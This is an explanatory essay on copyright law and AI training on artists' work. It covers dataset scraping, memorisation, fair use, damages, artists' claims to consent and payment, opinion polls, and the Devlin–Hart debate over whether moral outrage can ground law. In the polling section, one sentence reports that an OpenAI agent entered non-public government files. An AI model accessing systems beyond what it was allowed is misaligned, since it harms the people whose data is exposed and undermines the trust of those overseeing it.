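# AI training on artists' work: copyright disputes, proposed statutes, and the limits of moral outrage as a basis for law

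## What copyright protects and where training makes copies

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) models produce text, images, music or video in response to a written request. Developers train these models by running them over a very large body of existing works and gradually adjusting their numerical settings until their output follows the patterns in those works. The works include novels, news articles, songs, photographs and drawings, and most of their creators never gave permission. Many artists call this theft. AI companies reply that extracting patterns from published work takes nothing that belongs to the author, and that licensing every item would be impractical. Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits in the United States and others in Europe, while legislators have proposed many rules and passed few.

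Most of these disputes turn on copyright, a body of law much older than the technology and a good deal narrower than the complaint.

### What the owner controls

Under U.S. law (17 U.S.C. § 102), copyright protects an original work from the moment its author fixes it in a lasting form, such as ink on paper or a file on a disk, with no application required. Section 106 gives the owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or film version), distribute copies to the public and, for most kinds of work, perform or display it publicly. Anyone who does one of these things without the owner's permission infringes the copyright unless an exception applies.

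A complaint that a company "used" somebody's drawings has no basis in copyright unless the claimant can point to a copy, an adaptation or another act reserved to the copyright owner. Reading a work, studying it, learning a technique from it and competing with its author are not reserved acts. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that the claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work.

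Copyright protects original expression but not ideas. Section 102(b), which LawShelf's *What Can be Copyrighted* reproduces, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Suppose an illustrator draws a fox in a yellow raincoat waiting at a bus stop, in thick ink lines and muted washes. The drawing itself, with its particular pose, composition and details, is protected expression. A fox in a raincoat is an idea, so anyone may draw another. The thick lines and muted washes are a style, which courts also leave unprotected, even if the artist spent twenty years developing it and buyers recognise it at once.

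The boundary is harder to find with characters, because protection for a well-known character extends beyond any single picture of it. The law professor Matthew Sag describes a "Snoopy problem" for AI, in which a model is more likely to produce a copy of something the more abstractly the law protects it. Some developers may have chosen to stay well clear of the boundary. The Copyright Office cites a 2024 report that OpenAI's ChatGPT had hidden instructions not to make images in the style of artists whose latest work came after 1912. Copyright law would not have required such a rule. The evidence for it is ChatGPT's own answer to a user trying to extract the instructions, so it deserves some caution.

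The artist who made a work may not own its copyright. If an illustrator made it as an employee, the law treats the employer as the author. Freelancers can sign their rights away, and in publishing and recorded music they often do, leaving the publisher or label with the copyright and the artist with a claim to royalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, only the "legal or beneficial owner" of an exclusive right may sue over its infringement. A "beneficial owner" can include an author who gave up title in exchange for royalties. An artist who took a flat fee for all rights generally cannot sue or stop the new owner from licensing the work to an AI company.

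### One drawing's route into a model

Suppose the illustrator kept the rights and posted the fox picture on a portfolio website. The illustrator has permitted the copy on the site's server. The web page links to the image file and usually includes a line of "alt text" describing the picture for people who cannot see it.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has archived large parts of the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. LAION, a German non-profit research group, used that archive to build LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators. According to the paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann et al., 2022), the group searched the archive's metadata for image links with alt text and downloaded the raw images. It discarded items with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches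 a caption, to remove poor matches, about 90 per cent of the total. Some 5.85 billion pairs remained.

LAION published a list of links and captions, without the pictures. LAION's *Questions, answered* compares its datasets to indexes of the internet and adds that the group discarded the photographs after scoring them. One professor told the Copyright Office that LAION had never downloaded image files, but LAION's own account contradicts this, since it had to copy the photographs to score them.

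A German court has ruled on that step. The Berlin photographer Robert Kneschke had a picture on the stock-photo site Bigstock, where it appeared with a watermark, according to the law firm CMS. LAION downloaded it even though the site prohibited automated scraping, as Hogan Lovells recounts in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that the download was a reproduction but that a statutory exception permitted it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

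A developer who wants to train on the list has to download the pictures again. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told the Copyright Office that it trained on a filtered subset of two billion image and caption pairs. Downloading the fox picture makes another copy, and engineers make more when they move files between storage systems, convert formats and assemble filtered subsets. The Office found that most commenters on its study accepted, or did not dispute, that this stage engages the reproduction right. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. It also doesn't help that the picture was "publicly available", since that phrase can mean merely that it was on the internet.

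For the training run, the developer then copies the dataset to fast storage, and the computers load the pictures into memory in batches. With a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, the software adds random noise to the fox picture, has the model estimate the noise from the noisy picture and the caption, and measures the error. It then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its next estimate slightly better.

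Temporary copies in memory count under the statute only if they last for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court found that a program loaded into a computer's working memory for a technician to inspect met this requirement. Another found that a video buffer holding each fragment for at most 1.2 seconds did not. This question may matter little for training, since the developer has already made durable copies by that stage.

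The harder dispute is over the finished weights. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, supported this by comparing file sizes. Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000. Spread over two billion pictures, the weights have room for roughly two bytes each, not enough to store a thumbnail. But some pictures can take up far more of the weights than others. When researchers prompted an image model with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned an almost exact copy of a portrait from the training data, which can only have come from the weights. A model's ability to reproduce parts of its training works closely or word for word is called memorisation.

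The Office would decide the question work by work, so copying a model's weights infringes the copyright in the fox only if the weights retain substantial protected expression from it. This puts people who never trained a model at some risk, because many developers release weights for others to download. One version of Meta's Llama 3 had over six million downloads in a single month. Courts in Europe have begun to rule on the question. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, England's High Court rejected a claim that Stable Diffusion's weights were themselves infringing (Adde, 2026).

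A model is more likely to memorise an image that is duplicated in its training data, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a film poster that thousands of sites have reposted than a picture of a fox on one portfolio page, though the Office notes that unusual items also seem prone to memorisation.

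Finally, someone types a request for a fox in a raincoat. If the result closely resembles the illustrator's drawing, it probably infringes the reproduction right, and perhaps the right to make derivative works. If it shows a different fox in the same thick lines and muted washes, it has borrowed an idea and a style, and the illustrator has no claim over the output, however many sales it costs. The claim that remains concerns the copies made earlier, out of public view. (Some systems also look up web pages while composing an answer, which makes fresh copies that have nothing to do with training.)

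### Fair use and the closed lists

Copying without permission is not the end of the matter in the United States, because the defendant can plead fair use. Judges invented the doctrine and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. A court weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, in relation to the whole;
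4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The defendant carries the burden of proof. Courts have no formula for combining the factors and may consider others. The Supreme Court also requires judges to examine each use separately. In 2023 it considered a magazine licence for Andy Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled only on the licensing and expressed no view on Warhol's creation of the picture decades earlier. In the case of the fox, a court might therefore excuse the copies made for training but condemn a near-identical output, or excuse one developer's training and not another's.

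European judges have no such general power. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a defendant who has copied a work must fit within an exception listed in legislation. British law allows "fair dealing", but only for named purposes such as private study, criticism, news reporting and parody. The Hamburg judges therefore had to decide whether LAION's download fell within section 44b of the German Copyright Act, not whether LAION had behaved fairly. Section 44b permits copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of works) unless the owner has reserved the right.

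An open standard can cover a technology that no legislator foresaw, but everyone is left unsure how it applies until somebody litigates the question. A closed list is easier to plan around, but it goes out of date, and only the legislature can update it.

### Registration, damages and judgment without trial

Copyright arises without formalities, but the owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing in the United States. An owner who registers only after the infringement began, and more than three months after publication, loses the right to statutory damages and legal fees. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering, but the same limits on damages and fees apply to them.

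Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2025), a copyright owner who wins an infringement case receives either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. It can award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to suspect it was infringing.

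For an illustrator with forty drawings, all registered in time, statutory damages ordinarily range from $30,000 to $1.2 million, with a ceiling of $6 million for wilful infringement. The number of copies a developer made of each drawing doesn't affect these amounts. If the drawings were published in a single book, the range could fall to that for one work, because all the parts of a compilation count as one. An illustrator who didn't register in time has to prove actual loss or the developer's profits from those particular drawings, which may come to very little when they are forty among two billion images.

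Courts can also order an infringer to stop and order infringing copies destroyed. They may award legal fees to the winning side, which can make a weak claim expensive to bring. The owner has three years to sue after the claim accrues.

Many of these cases never reach a jury. Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that the important facts are not in dispute. Both sides have collected evidence by then, and a party that has the burden of proof on a point but no evidence for it can lose. In June 2025 two federal judges in California decided at this stage whether training on books was fair use.

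### What binds a judge

Federal trial judges have to follow only the Constitution, the statutes, the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their own region. Other trial judges' rulings can influence them, but those rulings bind only the parties. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued ROSS Intelligence for copying Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. Dunning and Bepko (2026) report in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that the Delaware judge rejected ROSS's fair use defence and then sent two questions he called "hard" to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. The appeals court's September 2026 decision binds trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Judges in California and New York, who have most of the big AI cases, may follow it but don't have to.

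A judge may adopt or ignore the reasoning in an amicus brief, which is an argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The same is true of the Copyright Office's study, which the Office wrote under its statutory duty to advise Congress. Dunning and Bepko describe the study as "not controlling". Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* says it has some persuasive authority but notes that its release was unusual. The Office published it unfinished in May 2025, less than 24 hours before the dismissal of its head, Shira Perlmutter.

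Official advice now also conflicts. The Copyright Office thought some unlicensed training might fail the fair use test. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI and urging the court to reject any argument that training on copyrighted texts breaks the law (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Judges can consider the reasoning in both documents but don't have to follow either. Congress could overrule the agencies and the courts by passing a statute, but the White House asked it in a March 2026 policy framework to leave the fair use question to the courts.

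## What artists object to, and how widely the objection is shared

Artists' complaints about training seldom follow the distinctions in copyright law. David Baldacci, a former trial lawyer who has written sixty novels, gave one of the fullest versions of these complaints to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 16 July 2025. His son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a Baldacci novel, and within seconds it produced three pages of familiar plot lines and character names. In *Statement of David Baldacci* (2025), he said it felt as though someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination" and emptied it.

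Baldacci called this stealing, and most of the organised campaigns use the same word. Whatever it means in law, it covers at least four complaints. The company did not ask the author, did not name the author, did not pay, and then sold a product that competes with the author's own. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) describes a popular framework, the "3 Cs" of consent, credit and compensation, which covers the first three. The complaints need separate treatment because a company can resolve one without resolving the others. If it pays a generous fee to an author who had refused, it has addressed payment but not consent.

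### Permission and credit

The argument for consent starts from the tie between a work and its maker. Hegel held in *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1820) that people make their will real by putting it into external things, and later writers on copyright applied the idea to art. On this view, a drawing carries its maker's choices and something of the maker's character, so the maker keeps a say over what others do with it. Training AI on the drawing without asking therefore wrongs the maker, even if the maker loses nothing.

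In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, participants call training "stealing" and "theft", but one calls it an "invasion of privacy", a complaint about the self more than about property. Having no way to opt out made that participant's fears worse.

An illustrator who posts a fox in a raincoat on a portfolio site expects strangers to look at it, save it and perhaps imitate it. One participant in the same study used the example of fan art to answer the obvious objection that the works were public. Fan artists condemn "tracing", or directly copying another fan's picture without credit or consent, but they accept drawing over a "base", a template that somebody has put online for the purpose. Both pictures are public, but their artists expected other people to use them differently.

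Artists' expectations are a good answer to "it was on the internet", but they are a weak basis for a right. A savage review or a parody also defeats an artist's expectations, and few people want artists to have a veto over critics. Expectations change too. Anyone who posts a drawing in 2026 knows that scrapers may collect it, but it would be odd to treat that knowledge as permission. Defenders of consent therefore have to appeal to what artists are entitled to expect, not what they predict, and give a reason for the entitlement. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers one by comparing the treatment of shared work as free to take with colonial enclosure. The comparison goes too far, because enclosure drove people off land they had used, while copying a drawing for training doesn't take it away from the artist.

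Publishers and record labels may not like the argument from personality, because if the tie is between a work and its maker, a licence from the company that owns the copyright does not settle the matter. Cambridge University Press seems to have recognised this. It says it wrote to thousands of its book authors in 2024 to give them a say over the use of their work in language models, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*.

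Credit rests on the same tie, and it also has a practical use, since a freelancer's name brings in the next commission. Developers could publish a list of an image model's two billion sources, as artists want, but it would do little for any one artist's reputation. Credit can even make matters worse when the link to one author is plain. Baldacci, for example, complained that people can use his name to sell an AI-written book by saying that it reads just like a David Baldacci novel.

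### Payment

Baldacci told the senators that AI companies could have fed their systems every dictionary in the world if all they needed was words, but that they wanted finished stories with convincing characters and dialogue, a craft authors had earned "with the sweat of our brows". His argument is that people own the fruits of their labour, so the companies owe authors for taking those fruits and making money from them.

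The classic source for the first premise is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people own their labour, and that whoever mixes it with something unowned comes to own that thing, provided that enough and as good remains for others. Writing meets this condition more easily than farming does, because a new novel doesn't reduce the number of novels others could write. But Locke's argument gives little guidance on how far the claim extends. Robert Nozick asked, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea. Baldacci's labour plainly gives him a claim to his novels, but the dispute is over whether it also gives him a claim to whatever a reader or a machine learns from them.

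President Trump compared AI training to the way people learn by reading, in mid-2025 remarks quoted in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), and said that paying for every article or book was "not doable". Human artists do learn from one another without paying, but Baldacci disputes the comparison from his own experience. He says he read everything John Irving wrote, yet none of his own novels reads remotely like one of Irving's, because he could not remember every line and because he read out of love, without meaning to copy.

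Neither half of that answer is as strong as it sounds. Models don't keep every line either, apart from the works they have memorised. ChatGPT could also have picked up some of Baldacci's plots and character names from reviews and fan pages, so the three pages alone don't prove that it trained on the novels. As for love, a cynical writer who reads thrillers only to extract the formula wrongs nobody. IPWatchdog's *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft* (2025) reports that the law professor Bhamati Viswanathan made a different argument at the same hearing, that nobody who stole library books in order to learn would call it fair use. Her argument works against a company that downloaded pirated copies, but not against a developer that bought every book.

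A better reply to the comparison with human learning is that AI training happens on a much larger scale. A person learns from a few thousand books in a lifetime, usually after somebody has paid for the copies, and then competes as one more writer. A developer copies millions of works, finishes in months and sells the result to many people at once. People came to tolerate free learning when only humans could do it, and their tolerance may have depended on the limits of what one person can read and write. The difference in scale doesn't show that developers owe money, but it does mean the comparison with human learning can't settle the question alone.

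Artists can also argue for payment on the basis of unjust enrichment, the principle in law and ethics that someone who gains at another's expense without good grounds should give up the gain. They then don't have to prove that they own everything a model has learned. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) uses the term "unjust enrichment" to describe what artists' lawsuits contest. Baldacci made this argument in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), writing that AI companies pay for the electricity that runs their data centres and so should pay for the books as well.

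The difficulty is the phrase "at another's expense", because the illustrator still has the fox. If the expense is the unpaid licence fee, the argument assumes that somebody owed a fee, which is what it set out to show. Artists can reply that a trade in such licences exists. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes the music business's long-standing custom that anyone who uses a song asks and pays. The Australian Recording Industry Association's *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* counts 27 deals between AI companies and the music industry by October 2026. So for recorded music, at least, the missing fee is not just theoretical.

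Developers can also argue that any single work contributes almost nothing. If a company set aside $1 billion for the two billion pictures in a training set like Stable Diffusion's, an equal split would come to 50 cents a picture, or $20 for an illustrator with forty drawings. Artists answer that small takings add up, as when a bank clerk skims one cent from each of a million accounts and ends up with $10,000. Baldacci calls creative works the "sine qua non" of the products, which is hard to deny for all the books together but doesn't raise the illustrator's share.

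The same reasoning also works against the developers, because if one drawing adds almost nothing, they lose almost nothing by leaving it out. A contribution's small size may justify a small payment, but it gives no reason to override the artist's refusal. That changes only when a great many artists refuse together, which would deprive developers of varied, high-quality material.

### Competition from a machine built on one's own work

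In *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022), Ghosh and Fossas described image generators as exploitative because models train on artists' work without permission and profits in the art market shift from artists to model owners. Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and often add that the victim may still gain from the deal. Here the unfairness would lie in artists' weak bargaining position. Developers need artists' work in bulk, no single artist can hold out for terms, and the finished product competes with the artists who supplied the material.

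Competition on its own wrongs nobody. Photography took a good deal of trade from portrait painters, who had no claim against photographers. Artists say that this case differs because nobody made the camera out of paintings. Baldacci wrote that authors are losing work to systems "that their own books were used to create". He also reported that AI-written knockoffs now appear on sale on the day of a big book's release or earlier. (His figure for falling incomes, a 42 per cent drop in authors' median earnings, covers 2009 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed.)

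But if a developer trained a model entirely on licensed and out-of-copyright work, and it competed just as hard, the illustrator would lose the same commissions and the charge of exploitation would mostly disappear. Much of the fear about livelihoods is therefore about what these systems can do, and a rule requiring permission would leave a good part of it unaddressed. Baldacci's answer is that a licence brings in some income to soften the loss and lets authors limit imitative output. That is true for authors with enough leverage to get such terms, which the illustrator with forty drawings probably lacks.

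Defenders of training reply that the public gains. In a poll for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, 68 per cent of British voters said they used AI assistants, and 72 per cent of those users said they had benefited personally (*British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training*, 2026). A public benefit can justify using something without its owner's consent, but it is less clear why it should justify not paying, since a government that takes a field to build a road pays the farmer. Baldacci added that if he stole the companies' source code and tried to profit from it, they would respond with a flood of lawsuits.

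The reply is strongest against what he calls "trillion-dollar companies" and weaker against LAION, a non-profit that gave its dataset away. The largest firms would barely notice a duty to pay, but it could stop a university laboratory altogether, and the exploitation argument gives no reason to want that.

### The campaigns, and the artists outside them

Organised protest had begun by 2023, when more than 40 organisations, including the Recording Academy and the Recording Industry Association of America, backed a new coalition called the Human Artistry Campaign. *AI and Copyright*, Aswad's report for Variety, covered the coalition's launch at the South by Southwest festival.

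The largest petition came from Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer who co-founded Jukedeck, an AI music company that TikTok's parent bought in 2019, according to The Art Newspaper (2024). His *Statement on AI Training*, published in October 2024, is a single sentence that describes unlicensed training as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and says it must not be permitted. The signatories include the visual artists Hans Haacke and Amoako Boafo, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, all five members of Radiohead, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and the thriller writer James Patterson (the last two reported by Fortune, 2024). Nearly 50,000 people eventually signed, according to Publishers Weekly.

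Newton-Rex also organised the silent album *Is This What We Want?*, released on 25 February 2025 to protest against a British plan to loosen the rules on training. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Hot Press (2025) reported that more than 1,000 musicians took part, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Hans Zimmer. Together, the twelve track titles spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies" (Richards, *1,000 artists including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn join silent AI protest*). Paul McCartney joined in November 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Is This What We Want?*. The musicians wanted the existing law left alone. Newton-Rex told Veltman (2025), for NPR, that training a commercial model without permission was already illegal in Britain, while the government said that the existing rules were holding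 back both the creative industries and the AI sector.

On 22 January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign followed with "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a series of newspaper advertisements and social media posts with more than 700 signatories. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) lists Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and R.E.M. among them, and the Authors Guild names the novelists Jonathan Franzen, George Saunders and Jodi Picoult. The campaign accuses technology companies of "theft on a grand scale", but its signatories ask only that AI companies seek licences, as some already do, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). Baldacci asked Congress for court orders to block pirate sites, a duty to disclose unlicensed training works, and labels on AI-generated content, but none of these measures would require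 a company to ask permission or pay.

Licensing suits record labels, publishers and famous authors, who own valuable rights and can bargain over them. It's less clear that it suits everybody else. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) gives the answers of about 250 artists, a small group, on what they would consider fair compensation:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Some form of payment (a flat fee or a share of revenue) | 34% |
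| No payment, but no for-profit use | 22% |
| Would donate the work freely | 20% |
| Rejected every option on the list | 10% |
| Other answers | 14% |

Only about a third of respondents wanted payment. One in five would have given their work away, and slightly more objected to anybody profiting from it, so a licence fee would not meet their objection. 61 per cent saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 46 per cent called them a positive development in art, so some people must have held both opinions. Agreement was widest on disclosure, with 81 per cent wanting developers to reveal in detail what they trained on.

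Some musicians have gone further and offered their own voices for AI use. In 2021 Holly Herndon released Holly+, a model of her voice for other people to use. In 2023 Grimes invited anyone to make songs with an AI version of hers in return for half the royalties. Because both musicians consented, their examples do little to support training without consent, but they do show that some artists will agree. *Yes, But Not Always* argues that consent can also depend on how AI is used, so an artist might accept one use and reject another.

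### Opinion polls

Petitions reflect only the people who care enough to sign, and official consultations have a similar bias. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of online replies to a British consultation favoured requiring licences in every case, but the government noted that many came from creators. Polls of the general public are a better guide. Most find majorities on the artists' side, though the size of the majority varies a great deal with the question.

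In May 2024 the polling company YouGov asked 12,876 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". 44 per cent said no, 20 per cent said yes, and the rest, more than a third, had no view either way. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which Newton-Rex cited to Publishers Weekly, the question mentioned permission, and 66 per cent opposed training without it, while 74 per cent thought rights holders should be paid.

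The most lopsided result comes from *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, in which Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Of 212 members of the public, 90 per cent said no and 4 per cent said yes. Among 76 people who research or build AI, 64 per cent said no and 31 per cent said yes. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European, so the 90 per cent shouldn't be read as a national figure. The wording may also have increased opposition, because "informed consent" is a term from medical ethics and hardly anyone is against it.

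CCIA's pollsters, Freshwater Strategy, got the opposite result in Britain in February 2026. By CCIA's summary, voters supported letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content", such as blogs, news articles and images, by a net 14 points, and AI users did so by 37. That wording likens the model to a student and mentions neither copyright nor payment. A month later, YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2026) asked 9,816 British adults about companies extracting artists' content to teach models "how to create similar content", wording that suggests imitation and competition. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 British adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher with an obvious interest, 67 per cent wanted companies to pay for what they had used and 9 per cent did not.

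These polls differ in date, country and sample as well as wording, so the gap can't be put down to the choice of verb alone. The answers may not conflict, because a person can like the idea of AI learning from the web and still think that somebody should pay for it. In ARIA's poll, for example, a third of Australians supported AI companies training models in their country, and 82 per cent of those supporters said that creators should decide whether their work is used.

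The RedBridge Group ran that poll for ARIA with 1,524 Australians on 8 to 10 October 2026. It found that 78 per cent would keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some companies then chose not to train in Australia, while 9 per cent would change the law. Support for the rule was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, income and education group. However, the record industry paid for the poll, and it came after an OpenAI agent had entered non-public government files, which made 68 per cent of respondents trust AI companies less. Most respondents would also notice no loss if companies trained elsewhere, because they would still have ChatGPT. Asking whether they would accept a worse or more expensive assistant to keep the rule would be a better test of their commitment.

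*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered American voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter AI regulation, even at the risk of losing the lead to China. That question was about AI regulation in general, but a U.S. poll for the Human Artistry Campaign covered copyright. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that protecting copyright was more popular than leading China in technology. But comparing the popularity of two aims does not require people to choose between them, and most people would like both.

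## Why a shared sense of wrong is not yet an enforceable rule

A judge could not decide a case by public opinion, even if every poll found a large majority on the artists' side. The judge needs an enforceable rule, which specifies whom it protects, what act it forbids, what a claimant must prove, which exceptions excuse the act, and what remedy follows.

London's engravers got an enforceable rule from Parliament in the 1730s. Printsellers were selling cheap copies of William Hogarth's *A Harlot's Progress*, and Hogarth and several other artists petitioned for protection. The Engraving Copyright Act, which took effect in June 1735, protected people who designed and engraved their own prints. For fourteen years nobody else could copy a print without the owner's written consent. Owners marked their claim by engraving their name and the publication date on the plate. Anyone who bought a plate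 from the owner could print from it. A copyist forfeited the pirated plates and owed five shillings for each print. Engravers who reproduced other people's paintings were not protected until a further Act about thirty years later.

"AI steals art" leaves out nearly everything an enforceable rule must specify. The injured party might be the illustrator or the publisher that bought the copyright. The thief might be LAION, which listed the pictures, the company that trained on them, a website that offers the finished model, or the user who typed the request. The theft might be downloading a file, adjusting a model's weights or selling lookalikes. The slogan provides no way to prove that a particular drawing was among two billion pictures. It makes no exception for art students or search engines, though most people who use it probably wouldn't want to ban either. It also doesn't settle whether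 the company should pay, delete the model or just stop.

The choice of rule determines who is liable. A rule against copying files would cover LAION, a non-profit, but not a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. A rule against lookalikes would leave out LAION and might cover a human imitator. People who agree that artists have been wronged would disagree about which rule to adopt.

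### Devlin, Hart and the twelve jurors

Strong public feeling may be enough to justify a law, leaving lawyers only to draft it. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, gave the best-known defence of a similar view in a 1959 lecture, reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He was answering the Wolfenden committee, which recommended in 1957 that Parliament stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, arguing that some private morality is not the law's business.

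Devlin argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together as much as its political institutions do, and that societies often begin to disintegrate when those moral bonds loosen. He reasoned that a society may use the law to protect whatever it needs to exist, as it does by punishing treason, so no part of morality lies beyond the law in principle. His test for the shared morality was "the man in the jury box". He considered an act immoral if any twelve people chosen at random could be expected to condemn it unanimously after discussion. He required signs of "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", not just dislike, and added that the law should respect privacy and tolerate as much freedom as a society can survive.

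The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in an article, *Immorality and Treason* (1959), and a book, *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart found no evidence that societies fall apart when their sexual morality changes. He also thought Devlin had moved from the plausible claim that a society needs some shared morality to the implausible claim that a society is identical with its current morality, so that any change destroys it. Hart separated "positive morality", the views a group actually holds, from "critical morality", the principles by which anyone can judge those views. Indignation is a fact about positive morality, and Hart wanted legislators to ask whether it rested on ignorance or misunderstanding before they acted on it.

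Hart's argument weakens the artists' case less than it might seem to. He and Devlin were arguing about private conduct with no obvious victim, whereas artists say they are the victims. Hart accepted laws against harming other people, though he would want evidence of the harm. He might also discount some of the anger, because many people imagine that an image generator cuts up stored pictures and pastes them together, which is not how a diffusion model works.

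Devlin's test is harder for artists to meet than it looks. In the YouGov poll of Americans, 44 per cent opposed training on the open internet. The chance that twelve people drawn at random from that population would all oppose it is about 1 in 19,000. Even at the 90 per cent that Loakman and Lin found, the chance would be only about 28 per cent. These figures are rough, because discussion would change some minds, but Devlin was asking for near-unanimity, and a poll majority falls far short of that. Even if artists met the test, Parliament would only be entitled to legislate and would still have to decide what to forbid.

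Hart was particularly critical of judges who punished immorality without a drafted rule. In 1961 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of Frederick Shaw, who had published a directory of prostitutes, for "conspiracy to corrupt public morals", an offence that no statute defined. Hart objected that people could not know in advance what such an offence covered. An AI developer could make the same objection if a court punished it for "stealing art". The objection would be weaker in a civil case than in a criminal one, but a company that may owe $150,000 for each work can fairly expect to know the rule.

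### Effort, theft and the news

American copyright law has turned down two of the artists' main arguments before, in cases that had nothing to do with AI.

Baldacci's appeal to the sweat of authors' brows resembles "sweat of the brow", a doctrine under which, for decades, some American courts protected works because of the labour that went into them. The Supreme Court ended it in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Feist, which published a telephone directory for a larger area than Rural's, copied listings from Rural, a Kansas telephone company that had refused to license them. The two directories shared 1,309 listings, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Court accepted that Feist had copied but found no infringement, because names and numbers are facts and Rural's alphabetical arrangement was not original. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor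 acknowledged that it may seem unfair for others to use the fruit of a compiler's labour without paying, but held that copyright exists to promote progress and rewards originality, not effort.

*Feist* weakens the claim that someone who spent years developing a style or craft must therefore own it. It doesn't affect Baldacci's ownership of his novels, which are plainly original.

In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether copyright infringement counts as theft. Paul Dowling had sold bootleg Elvis Presley records by post, and prosecutors charged him under both copyright law and a statute against moving stolen goods between states. The Court threw out the stolen-goods convictions by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that someone who infringes a copyright does not take physical control of it or "wholly deprive its owner of its use". Dowling's copyright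 convictions stood, so he had still committed a crime, but one with a different name, elements and penalties.

*Dowling* interpreted one statute and did not show that copying takes nothing from anybody, though developers sometimes cite it that way. Congress later named a 1997 law on criminal infringement the No Electronic Theft Act. Artists are entitled to use the word "theft" as Congress did, but they can't win a case with it.

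In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court did turn a complaint of unfairness into an enforceable right without a statute. During the First World War, the British and French governments barred INS from sending dispatches home over their cables. INS copied Associated Press (AP) stories from bulletin boards and early East Coast newspapers and telegraphed them west, sometimes in time to beat AP's own customers. Copyright did not protect the news in those stories, but the Court still upheld an order against INS because it was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown", which is nearly what artists say about AI companies.

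But AP could enforce the right only against a competitor, and only until its news had lost its commercial value. Newspaper readers could still repeat the news freely. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge and ideas, once published, are "free as the air to common use" and that legislatures are better placed than courts to make exceptions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have required INS to wait some hours or credit AP, a remedy that would suit today's demands for credit.

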